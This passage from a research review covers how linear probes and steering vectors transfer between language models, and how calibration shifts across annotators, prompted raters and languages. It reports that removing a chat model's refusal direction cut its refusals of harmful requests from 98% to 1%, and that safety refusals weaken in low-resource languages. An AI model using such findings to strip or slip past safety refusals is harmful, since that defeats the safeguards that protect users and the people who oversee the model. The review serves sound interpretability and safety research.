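The offset m cancels out for steering, but n leaves a constant, w_A·n, in the probe's score. In the example, leaving this constant out would make every text's score 0.5 too high. Sadeghi and Becker evaluate probes only by AUROC, which this constant doesn't affect, so their results don't show whether a transferred threshold or probability would be right.

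When a probe is carried from model A to model B through a regression map, the overall level of its scores will probably be wrong. Regression predictions usually vary less than the values they predict, so an imperfect map pulls every score towards that of an average neutral text. The probe's intercept, b_A, also still reflects the base rate of A's training data. If the transferred probe and a probe trained on B differ by a constant, that constant mixes a difference in training base rates with errors in the map. Running a few labelled texts through B would correct the level, much as measuring a few samples of known protein content corrects the readings of a second spectrometer.

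### Three model families

Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested both concepts on all six ordered pairs of models, which gives twelve cases. They compared each transferred probe with the target model's own probe, and each transferred steering vector, which is a mean difference, with the target's own. In a separate experiment they did the same for "unknown", a concept that marks factual questions the model fails to answer correctly, mostly because it declines to answer.

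| | Truthfulness | Sentiment | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above-chance AUROC that the probe keeps | 81–91% | 86–91% | 89–96% |
| Effect that the steering vector keeps | 44–69% | 65–93% | 30–79% |

If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96, a transferred probe that keeps 81% of the above-chance part has an AUROC of 0.87. The probe kept a larger share than the steering vector in 11 of the 12 main cases.

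Part of this advantage comes from the AUROC scale. AUROC changes little near its maximum, so a probe at 0.97 that loses a third of the separation between the classes still has an AUROC of 0.90 and keeps 84% of its above-chance performance. The probes kept 65% to 79% of their separation, and by that measure they beat the steering vectors in nine of twelve cases. For "unknown", the probes beat the steering vectors in all six pairs on both scales.

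Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to call a concept strongly shared if the transferred direction kept at least 80% of its performance, and weakly shared if it kept less than 50%. By these criteria, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive, mostly because the transferred steering vector kept between 50% and 80% of its performance. In one case, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, the models shared the probe but not the steering vector. In two cases, sentiment from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen, they shared both. The twelve cases involve only three models, so a quirk of one model affects many of them.

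The maps may cause some of the steering loss. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations for new neutral texts, but only 13% to 47% for the concept texts. The study doesn't rule out that a better map might carry steering vectors as well as probes.

Experiments supported the derivation of the two rules. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to carry probes into Gemma, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of their above-chance AUROC, where a negative share means the probe ranked examples worse than chance. In all twelve cases, steering vectors had less effect when carried by the probe rule than by the steering rule.

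### Successors of the same base model

If developers train a new model from an existing one, the new model starts with the old model's coordinates, so a probe can be applied to it without a map between the two. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on 800,000 examples curated with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with safe ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", that use the same alarming words.

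Tsatsos defines the safety direction as the difference between the mean unsafe and mean safe activations. This direction rotated by 17° to 34° in the chat models and by 31° to 35° in the distilled ones. Yet AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.006 to +0.027 in the chat models and −0.011 to +0.010 in the distilled ones. The table gives the results for the distilled models.

| Base model | Rotation | AUROC on base model | AUROC on distilled model | Distilled model's own probe | Cosine of the rotation | Share of separation kept |
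|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.82 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.82 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.86 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.86 | 95% |

A 31° rotation can have little effect on a probe's AUROC. Suppose the class means are 2 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction. If the gap keeps its length but turns by 31°, the probe still captures 1.71 standard deviations of it, because the cosine of 31° is 0.86. The AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.89.

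The loss can even be zero. Suppose the means differ by 2 on the first coordinate, the only one the probe uses, and further training adds a difference of 1.2 on the second. The direction between the means rotates by 31°, but the gap on the first coordinate stays at 2, so the old probe's AUROC is unchanged. A new probe that used both coordinates would reach an AUROC of 0.95. This fits the finding that in all eight successors, a newly trained probe did better than the original probe did on the base model.

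If the second coordinate were also very noisy, the new probe would gain little from it, and the old probe would keep nearly all of the available separation. That may be why the shares in the last column are higher than the cosines, although Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory. The uncertainty is wide, and the chat models didn't show the pattern consistently.

The rotation isn't specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

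On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts in OR-Bench, as mentioned earlier. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38% to 68%, while AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.042. The prompts and labels were identical, so neither the base rate nor the annotators' standard can explain the increase in false alarms. The cause is probably a level failure.

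The original false alarms also show what the probes detect. The base models' probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions and separated toxic prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94. The AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.84 when alarming but harmless prompts replaced the ordinary ones. A classifier that only counts short sequences of characters reached 0.64 on this harder task. The probes therefore partly detect the appearance of harm, and a successor model that processes the same alarming words could preserve that signal without representing harm itself.

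### Truthfulness and refusal after further training

How well probes and concept vectors transfer depends on the concept, even within one family of models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained difference-of-means probes for truthfulness on Llama-3.1-8B and applied them to its chat version. On six sets of statements, the transferred probes were between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the chat model's own probe. The base model's truth vector also steered the chat model about as well as the chat model's own vector.

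Refusal vectors, by contrast, transferred poorly from the base model to the chat model. The chat model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the activations cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Adding the chat model's own vector made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's vector made it refuse only 8% of them.

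The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so it had little refusal behaviour from which to extract a direction. Models learn to refuse during chat training, but they mostly learn to tell true statements from false ones before it. Du and colleagues tested refusal only by steering, so a probe for refusal might still transfer.

### Between unrelated model families

Early evidence for transfer between models came from model stitching, which connects two networks through a trained map. Lee and Kondor note that affine maps can carry probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes in one family. Sadeghi and Becker took their two rules from a 2025 stitching study by Alan Chen, Jack Merullo and others. Sadeghi and Becker point out that the study tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so its results can't show which transfers better.

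Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, ran 48 neutral "anchor" prompts through each model and described every other activation by its cosine similarity to each of the 48 anchor activations. These 48 numbers don't change if a model's coordinates rotate or all stretch by the same factor, so a logistic probe trained on them in one model can run on another without a fitted map between the two.

The models were small versions of Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each gave honest and deceptive answers about 24 facts. Probes transferred between families with a mean AUROC of 0.933 when both models' lies came from the same role-play instruction. The mean was 0.821 when one model's lies came from that instruction and the other's came from a bluffing game.

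The instructions to lie were also longer than the plain questions, so Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts to match their length. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the ranking was reversed. The filler had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3's activations, so Nyoma could not determine whether the probe had relied on length or the filler had disrupted the test.

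Nyoma's method also removes information about the base rate. It standardises the 48 numbers separately within each model, which gives the average text the same score in both. This does no harm when half of each model's texts are lies, as in these experiments. If only 5% of the target's texts were lies, it would shift the scores of honest texts upwards and produce false alarms, which AUROC would not reveal.

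Lee and Kondor stacked eleven probes for Qwen2.5-7B into one matrix and kept only the directions that at least one probe uses. They then used texts without concept labels to fit a map from the target model's activations to those directions. The table shows the AUROC of five of these probes in the original model, in Mistral-7B, and in a network with random weights.

| Concept | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
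|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes did at least as well as probes trained on 500 labelled texts in the target model. The probe for jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules) transferred much less well, although the original probe was just as accurate.

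Lee and Kondor also used the transferred probes to pick the best of eight answers to each prompt, and the share of harmful requests that Mistral complied with fell from 74% to 58%. The drop is a practical benefit of a good ranking, but this experiment doesn't test the threshold.

### Weaker results

Two other studies suggest that unrelated models represent truth and morality differently, but neither uses a map like those above to transfer a probe.

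Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, trained a separate probe on each attention head to tell correct answers from invented ones, given a context passage or image. They used each probe's accuracy as the head's "Truth Score". The scores of a language model and its multimodal descendants correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 when both sets of scores came from comparable data, and at 0.51 to 0.64 across different datasets in the Vicuna family. Between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B, the correlation was 0.04 to 0.08.

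Heads within a layer have no natural order, however. Reordering them along with their weights doesn't change a model's outputs, but it scrambles a comparison by head number. Two unrelated models could therefore have equally good truth heads and show almost no correlation because those heads are in different positions. Choi and colleagues rotated Vicuna's head probes with a Procrustes map, tested them on Mistral, and found that the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.31. This comparison still pairs heads by number, so it may underestimate what the models share. The high correlations within a family are easier to interpret, because descendants inherit the order of the heads and further training barely changes their weights.

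Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, trained probes to estimate how much a step of moral reasoning draws on each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B. This large gap is only weak evidence that the two models represent moral theories at different layers, because 26 of Llama's layers and 14 of Qwen's were almost as good as the best, and the training of Qwen's probes failed in 23 late layers.

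The result shows that researchers can't assume layers with the same number in different models correspond. Sadeghi and Becker paired layers at about 44% of each model's depth, where their probes worked about as well as at the best layer. For the moral probes, pairing layers at that depth could easily miss the most informative layer in one of the models.

### What might explain the differences

Much of the difference between the strong and weak results comes from the method. The successful transfers between families used either a fitted map or anchors to put two models in common coordinates, while the weak results came from comparing heads or layers by position. A probe can transfer well even if the correlation between positions is low.

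Among the actual transfers, results differ a lot between concepts, even with the same pair of models and the same map. The AUROCs of the sentiment and jailbreaking probes were almost equal in Qwen but differed by 0.30 in Mistral. This may be because "jailbreaking" depends on what a particular model has learned to refuse, but Lee and Kondor don't test this. Prompt length also matters for at least one model, Phi-3. No study varies the method, the concept and the prompts separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

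The studies also measure different things, and only some of their measures depend on the level of the scores.

| Study | How directions move | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Becker | Affine and Procrustes maps | AUROC for probes, size of the steering effect |
| Tsatsos | Unchanged, within one lineage | AUROC and flag rates at a fixed threshold |
| Du and colleagues | Unchanged, within one lineage | Accuracy for probes, steering effects, refusal rates |
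| Nyoma | Similarity to shared anchors | AUROC |
| Lee and Kondor | Map restricted to what the probes use | AUROC, harmful answers after choosing the best of eight |
| Choi and colleagues | Rotation of head probes | Correlation between head accuracies |

Tsatsos gives the clearest evidence about score levels, finding that false alarms rose although the ranking held. A large shift in scores would also change accuracy, so the results of Du and colleagues suggest that truth probes kept roughly the right level, unless centring gave each model's activations the same mean.

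### From transfer to a shared concept

A deception probe from model A could work in model B even if the two models represent deception differently, because a flexible map between the models or a shared surface cue could produce the same AUROC.

An affine map can combine any of B's coordinates to approximate A's score. Suppose A has a coordinate for deception, while B only has coordinates for individual words that liars often use. A map could add up the word coordinates, and the transferred probe would work in B even though B has no representation of deception. Fitting the map without concept labels makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the same words might predict A's deception coordinate in neutral texts too.

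The network with random weights tests this explanation, because its activations depend on the words in a text but it has learned no concepts. Sentiment probes fell to chance in this network, so a flexible map alone can't explain their success in Mistral. Probes for harmful content reached an AUROC of 0.632, which is 0.132 above chance and almost half of the margin above chance in Mistral. The words may therefore account for a good part of that transfer.

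Another control is to use a less flexible map. Sadeghi and Becker's Procrustes maps could not stretch activations to amplify a weak signal, but they transferred probes about as well as the affine maps in 10 of 12 cases. The exceptions were the two transfers of sentiment into Gemma, where the probes kept 57% and 76% of their above-chance AUROC, compared with 86% and 91% under the affine maps.

Restricting the map doesn't help against surface cues, because both models receive the same text. If every lie in the test came from a long prompt, a probe for length would transfer perfectly between any two models that represent length. The remedy is to change the texts. Nyoma's switch from role-play to bluffing rules out a probe that recognises only one instruction, and for Qwen and SmolLM2, matching the lengths rules out a pure length detector. Neither change removes what the two instructions share,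 a request to say something false.

A classifier that uses only the text directly estimates how well surface cues alone predict the label. On the alarming OR-Bench prompts, Tsatsos's transferred probes beat the character-based classifier by at least 0.07 in AUROC in all four distilled models, so they used more than character patterns. A stronger text classifier might narrow that gap.

Steering can provide better evidence, because a direction for prompt length is unlikely to make a model prefer true answers. The truth vectors that Sadeghi and Becker transferred did make the target model prefer them, with 44% to 69% of the effect of the target's own vectors. Nyoma's deception direction failed a similar test within a single model. Adding it to honest answers about eight facts never produced a plausible lie, and subtracting it from lies never restored the truth. The direction indicates that a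 model is following an instruction to lie, but may not help cause the lie.

A carried steering vector can work without matching the target model's own vector. In the two transfers of sentiment into Gemma, the carried vector was nearly at right angles to Gemma's mean difference or pointed slightly away from it, yet it had about 70% of the mean difference's steering effect. Gemma's mean difference separated positive from negative reviews with an AUROC of only 0.63, so most of its length probably has little to do with sentiment. Here a low cosine would have been misleading evidence that the models don't share the concept.

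A failed transfer is ambiguous too. The jailbreaking probe may have done poorly in Mistral because Mistral represents jailbreaks differently, or because the map missed the relevant direction. Training a new probe on labelled Mistral activations would help to tell which. If the new probe also did poorly, a linear probe couldn't recover the concept from that layer. If it did well, the layer does contain information about jailbreaks, and the team could check whether a map fitted on texts closer to jailbreaks carries the old probe across.

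## Different annotators, raters and languages

Two probes can also disagree because different people labelled their training texts, or because one probe is used in a language it was not trained on. The best evidence on annotators and raters comes from fine-tuned classifiers and prompted language models. The evidence on languages includes several direct tests of probes on translated texts.

### One emotion, three datasets

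Öhman and Koufakou compared three English datasets, each with its own annotators and guidelines. GoEmotions contains 54,263 Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, XED contains 27,202 film subtitles labelled with eight, and BRIGHTER contains 5,643 social media texts. All three use the labels anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. With five shared labels and six ordered pairs of datasets, there are 30 comparisons.

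The earlier examples of "fear" and "surprise" come from one of their two experiments, in which a single fine-tuned model scored the same texts with a separate output for each dataset. Across all 30 comparisons, the average rank correlation was 0.76, and only three correlations were below 0.5. GoEmotions also has a "nervousness" label, which might cover some texts that would otherwise be labeled "fear". But combining the two barely narrowed the gap between the "fear" outputs that flagged 71% and 8% of the same texts.

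In the other experiment, they fine-tuned a separate model on each dataset and tested it against the labels of the other two. They compared each transferred model with a native model, one trained on the target dataset. The table shows how much worse the transferred models' Brier scores were, on average, when both models received the same correction.

| Correction | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.112 |
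| Expectation-maximisation, without labels | 0.122 |
| Shift by known base rates | 0.055 |
| Fitted intercept | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling | 0.029 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.023 |

Base rates matter, since correcting for the known ones halved the error. Expectation-maximisation, which assumes label shift, made the error slightly worse.

The transferred models are worse than they look from the small numbers at the bottom of the table. Of the original 0.112, 0.088 was miscalibration and 0.024 was lost discrimination. The native models' discrimination was only about 0.043, so the transferred models had lost 55% of it, and 82% for "surprise".

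In the transfer from BRIGHTER to GoEmotions, a fitted intercept cut the excess Brier score from 0.172 to 0.008, but the transferred models still discriminated poorly. Even with thresholds tuned on GoEmotions labels, their average F1 was 0.24, compared with 0.57 for the native models. The Brier score can be misleading here because each emotion is rare in GoEmotions, so a model that always predicts the base rate already has a low score, and poor discrimination adds little to it.

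Models trained on XED and tested on BRIGHTER failed in different ways for different emotions. For "fear", the error was mostly in the overall level of the predictions. A fitted intercept reduced the excess Brier score from 0.404 to 0.094, and with a new threshold F1 was only 0.03 below the native model's. For "surprise", isotonic regression still left an excess Brier score of 0.073, and F1 stayed 0.21 below the native model's even with a new threshold. The native model's AUROC for "surprise" was 0.88, so BRIGHTER's label is not especially hard to predict, but the AUROC of the model trained on XED was only 0.66.

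The XED and BRIGHTER outputs for surprise rank some texts very differently. "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" is near the 77th percentile for XED and the 5th for BRIGHTER, while "After we moved, they stopped immediately" is near the 16th for XED and the 89th for BRIGHTER.

Such differences can change the conclusion of a study. Öhman and Koufakou scored two collections of tweets, from 2016 and 2017, that none of the models had trained on. They converted the scores to percentile ranks, which removes any difference in level between the classifiers. Surprise was still higher in 2016 in the BRIGHTER output, by 2.4 percentile points on average, but higher in 2017 in the XED output, by 1.5 points. The tweets' own labels don't show which is right, because the share labelled as surprise was almost the same in both years.

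The number of labels needed for recalibration depended on the target. For XED, about 50 randomly chosen texts worked nearly as well as the full set of about 2,800. For GoEmotions, small random samples often contained no positives, but 25 texts were almost enough if they included both classes.

### Why agreement between classifiers is not enough

A transferred classifier can rank texts much as the native one does and still predict the target labels much less well. In 23 of the 30 comparisons, the two classifiers' rankings correlated at 0.70 or more, but in 15 of those 23 the transferred classifier lost at least half of the native one's discrimination. Across all 30, the correlation between rank agreement and lost discrimination was only −0.28.

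Part of the explanation is that the two experiments used different models. The outputs that ranked texts similarly belonged to one model trained on all three datasets, including the target's. The transferred models were trained on a single dataset that contained no texts from the target.

Two classifiers' scores can also correlate strongly with each other without correlating equally well with the labels. If their scores correlate at 0.8, and the native classifier's scores correlate with the labels at 0.5, the other classifier's correlation with the labels can be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. The range is this wide because the part of its scores that differs from the native classifier's may be the part that is related to the labels.

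Rank correlation also gives equal weight to all texts, while the ability to find a rare emotion depends mostly on the top of the list. Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts express surprise, and the native classifier ranks those 20 highest. Another classifier ranks the lowest 900 texts identically but puts the top 100 in random order. The rank correlation is still about 0.999 and the AUROC is about 0.96. However, only a fifth of its top 100 texts express surprise, so it has lost 82% of the native classifier's discrimination.

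A team needs some of the target annotators' labels to find out whether a classifier measures what those annotators labelled. Comparing two classifiers' scores can reveal a problem, but close agreement doesn't rule one out.

### Raters made from prompts

When a language model rates texts directly, the model and prompt take the place of the annotator. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 raters, none of which is an activation probe. Each rated 189 interviews on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that scores eight symptoms of depression for a total of 0 to 24. The interviewees had also filled in the questionnaire themselves, and 30% reached the usual screening threshold of 10.

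Two raters could rank people about equally well and still flag very different numbers of them. In typical configurations, Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.81 and Mistral 7B had 0.80, but out of 100 people, Qwen would flag 24 and Mistral 80. Across all raters, a rater's average overestimate of the questionnaire total explained 91% of the variation in the share flagged. Lin notes that this relation is partly built in, since both quantities come from the same scores.

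Among the 540 raters with an AUROC of at least 0.70, two raters drawn at random made opposite decisions about 40% of people. Lin splits this disagreement with a simple identity. For raters A and B, let a be the share of people only A flags, b the share only B flags, and m the share both flag. The total disagreement is a + b. The flag rates are

p_A = m + a and p_B = m + b,

so p_A − p_B = a − b. If a is at least as large as b, we can write a + b as (a − b) + 2b. If b is larger, the same step works with a and b swapped. In both cases,

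total disagreement = |p_A − p_B| + 2·min(a, b).

Suppose one rater flags 80 of 100 people, another flags 24, and 23 of the people they flag are the same. Then the first rater alone flags 57 people and the second alone flags one, so they disagree about 58. That total equals the difference between the numbers they flag, 56, plus twice the number that only the second rater flags.

### How many people, and which people

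Of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, 38 came from the difference in flag rates and about 2 from the second term. It would be natural to conclude that equal flag rates would leave a disagreement of about 2%. Lin checked this by having each rater select its 57 highest-scoring people, the number who had screened positive on their own questionnaires. Two raters still chose differently for 18% of people. On average, about 17 of one rater's 57 choices were missing from the other's. (This check used only the accurate raters whose scores average over the possible answers, which avoids ties.)

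The second term is small when flag rates are unequal because a rater can add only people the other didn't flag, which is at most 20% of people if the other flags 80%. Suppose two raters choose at random, one flagging 80% of people and the other 20%. The first alone flags 64% of people and the second alone flags 4%, so they disagree about 68%. In the identity, 60 of these 68 points count as a difference in flag rates, even though the raters' choices are unrelated. If both instead flag 30% at random, they disagree about 42% of people, and all of that disagreement is in the second term.

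The unequal flag rates make at least 38 points of disagreement unavoidable, but that is not the amount that would disappear if the rates were equal. A team that compares two probes at their current thresholds can make the same mistake, so it should also compare them with equal quotas.

Raters also disagreed about different people in the two comparisons. At the threshold of 10, almost half of the disagreement was about people who had reported few or no symptoms, because lenient raters flagged many of them. With equal quotas, two raters disagreed on only 9% of these people, compared with 27% of those with questionnaire totals of 10 to 14.

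A ranking can change without a change in the idea of depression behind it. In one answer format, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day", and in another this order was reversed. The reversal has no clinical meaning, but it changed a median of 20% of decisions at the threshold and 21% with equal quotas. Another instruction told the models to treat symptoms as absent unless the person explicitly reported them, which changes what counts as evidence. It changed 21% of decisions at the threshold but only 14% with equal quotas, so it altered the ranking less than reversing the answer order did.

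### Repairing the raters with 40 labels

Lin then used the questionnaire results of 40 interviewees to choose the accurate raters and reset their thresholds, and tested those raters on the other interviewees. With thresholds chosen to match the share of positives among the 40, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between two raters fell from 40% to 20%.

Flagging nobody would be right about 70% of the time, so an accuracy of 75% is only a small improvement. Reducing disagreement can also mean missing more cases. Recalibrating with a straight line reduced disagreement to 16%, but the median rater then found only 42% of the people who screened positive. A rule designed to keep at least 80% of the positives found 78% of them in new interviews, with 27% disagreement.

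More labels did not make the raters agree much more. When thresholds matched the share of positives, disagreement was 22% with 20 labels and 20% with 80. This is close to the 18% under equal quotas, as we would expect from a repair that only equalises the flag rates.

The main results held in 86 new interviews from the same laboratory, conducted by an automated interviewer. Disagreement was again 40% before the repair, and it fell to 21% after a repair using 40 labels from the new interviews. Corrections from the first set of interviews transferred less reliably. Subtracting each rater's average overestimate in the first set lowered the median share flagged from 51% to 23%, below the 34% of new interviewees who had screened positive. Reusing the prevalence-matched thresholds from the first set brought the median share flagged to 37%.

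Lin added the identity, the quotas and the 40-label repair after analysing the new interviews, so these results are exploratory. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Larger models may disagree less. No clinicians rated the interviews, so the study can't show whether people would agree more than the models did.

### Test items in translation

A language can shift all scores together or change some texts more than others. Psychometricians study the second case as differential item functioning, which the earlier example of a translated anxiety questionnaire illustrated. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied the idea to 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. They tested 61 configurations of commercial language models, again by prompting them. They model the log-odds that model j responds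 safely to prompt i in language L as

α_i · [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)].

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ is how much that safety changes in the given language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the remaining gap specific to the prompt. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

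If every τ were zero, translation would make all prompts harder or easier by the same amount. But responses alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from every τ gives the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose as anchors the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages, and kept τ close to zero for those prompts. Survey researchers need anchors for the same reason. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, used anchors to show that Black and White Americans use some answer categories differently, which explains only part of the gap in their scores.

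Including the prompt-specific gaps raised the model's AUROC for predicting held-out responses from 0.89 to 0.94. The gap was larger than the language-wide effect for 44% of the non-anchor prompts in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, but bad translations caused some of the largest. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Native speakers also examined 30 prompts with large gaps and perfect translations. They found cultural mismatches in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution or a phrase that sounded less threatening in their language.

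Twenty-two of the 61 model configurations, including all those of Grok and DeepSeek, were less safe in English than in languages with little training data. A single correction for all non-English text would therefore move some models' scores in the wrong direction.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) found similar shifts in ordinary benchmarks. They tested about 100 open models on translated mathematics problems (MGSM) and general knowledge questions (Global MMLU). After they corrected for each language's overall difficulty, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the knowledge questions were still significantly harder or easier than in English. For Swahili, the shares were 63% and 69%.

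How sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones was even less consistent across languages than its difficulty. Rankings of the mathematics problems in different languages agreed at 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for sharpness, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical order). This resembles the non-uniform differences in the anxiety example, though Dhar and colleagues could test individual questions only for shifts in difficulty.

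### Probes on translated text

Translation is a useful test for probes because researchers can keep the same examples and labels in every language. If harmful requests stay harmful in translation and harmless ones stay harmless, the base rate and the annotators' standard stay the same. A drop in performance must then come from the translation or from how the language model represents the new language.

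Some probes rank translated texts almost as well as the originals. Wiryadi (2026) applied the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues to Indonesian translations of their test sets, without retraining the probes. The average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 in Gemma-3-12B. Nyoma trained a deception probe on English lies and found an AUROC of 1.0 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even with prompts of matched length. These AUROCs don't show whether a threshold set on English texts would work in the other languages.

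Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, also looked at score levels. They computed a direction as the difference between the mean activations of harmful and harmless prompts in ten widely used languages, then applied it to 13 others, including six "low-resource" languages, for which little training text exists. The direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, but harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages. The three models tested refused 44% of harmful prompts in those languages, compared with 88% in the widely used ones.

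Every language had the same numbers of harmful and harmless test prompts, so a correction for base rates would be zero. The level had shifted for another reason. Resetting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples from the new language often improved classification. With so few examples, this worked better than computing a new direction.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the ranking survived only because the harmless prompts were too easy to distinguish from harmful ones. They trained logistic probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions in one condition and resembled harmful requests in the other. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B.

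| Language | Everyday negatives | Look-alike negatives |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave similar results. With look-alike negatives, the probes therefore failed at ranking in low-resource languages, which no change of threshold can fix. These results are consistent with Aziz and colleagues' finding that a new threshold helps with clearly harmless prompts, but limit their conclusion that the models still represent harmfulness well.

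Poor translation could explain part of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same match, but AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. However, a measure of overall similarity could miss an error in a single word, and one word can separate a harmful request from its harmless look-alike, as in "kill a Python process". The same program also translated in both directions, so the second translation might have reversed errors from the first.

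Telugu and Amharic words also split into many tokens, which may weaken the signal at the last token, where the probe reads the activation. But Hindi words split into about as many tokens as Amharic words in Qwen, and the Hindi probe did much better. The study's nine languages are too few to separate the effect of token splitting from that of the amount of training text.

Translation sometimes changes the base rate. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would solve a mathematics problem. The label was whether the model succeeded, which depends on the language. Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the problems in English but only 15% in Swahili.

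Across nine translations, the English-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.729, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each language. Its calibration was much worse, with an expected calibration error of 0.125 compared with 0.031. A probe trained on the same number of examples, spread over all ten languages, had an AUROC of 0.741 and a calibration error of 0.043.

Paganelli and colleagues used such probes to choose which of several models should answer each problem. Platt scaling of the English-trained probes closed only 26% of the gap in routing performance between them and the multilingual probes. But they fitted a single curve for all languages, and no single curve can fit languages with such different success rates. The change in base rate from English to Swahili would alone require an offset of −2.7 in log-odds. The 26% therefore probably understates what a separate correction for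 each language could achieve.

Even a separate offset might not be enough, because label shift is unlikely to hold here. The problems a model solves in Swahili are probably easier than the ones it solves in English, so the positive examples probably differ between the two languages.

### Probes trained on different groups' labels

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare activation probes trained on labels from different demographic or cultural groups. Such groups do label texts differently. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised labels for toxicity and hate speech in several datasets to the annotators' ethnicity and gender.

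Researchers have so far used other methods to study the question. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) trains a whole classifier whose prediction depends on the annotator's group and on the group a comment is about. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) fits separate directions in each language for emotional qualities, such as how pleasant a word is, and compares the directions across languages. It uses word embeddings instead of a language model's activations. Its results are exploratory because differences between the text collections could look like differences between cultures.

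*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) uses linear probes on activations to predict how a demographic group answered survey questions, including groups left out of training. The survey answers are the groups' own opinions, not their judgements of the same texts, so the results can't show whether two groups mean the same thing by "toxic".

A dataset that records who gave each label would allow a direct test. Researchers could compute each text's activation once and train one probe per group of annotators on the same texts. Differences between the probes then could not come from the language model or the mix of texts. To estimate how much the probes would differ from noise alone, researchers could split one group's annotators at random and train a probe on each half. They would also need to compare the groups' labels text by text, because stricter groups would still label fewer texts positive, which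 can rotate a probe's fitted direction.
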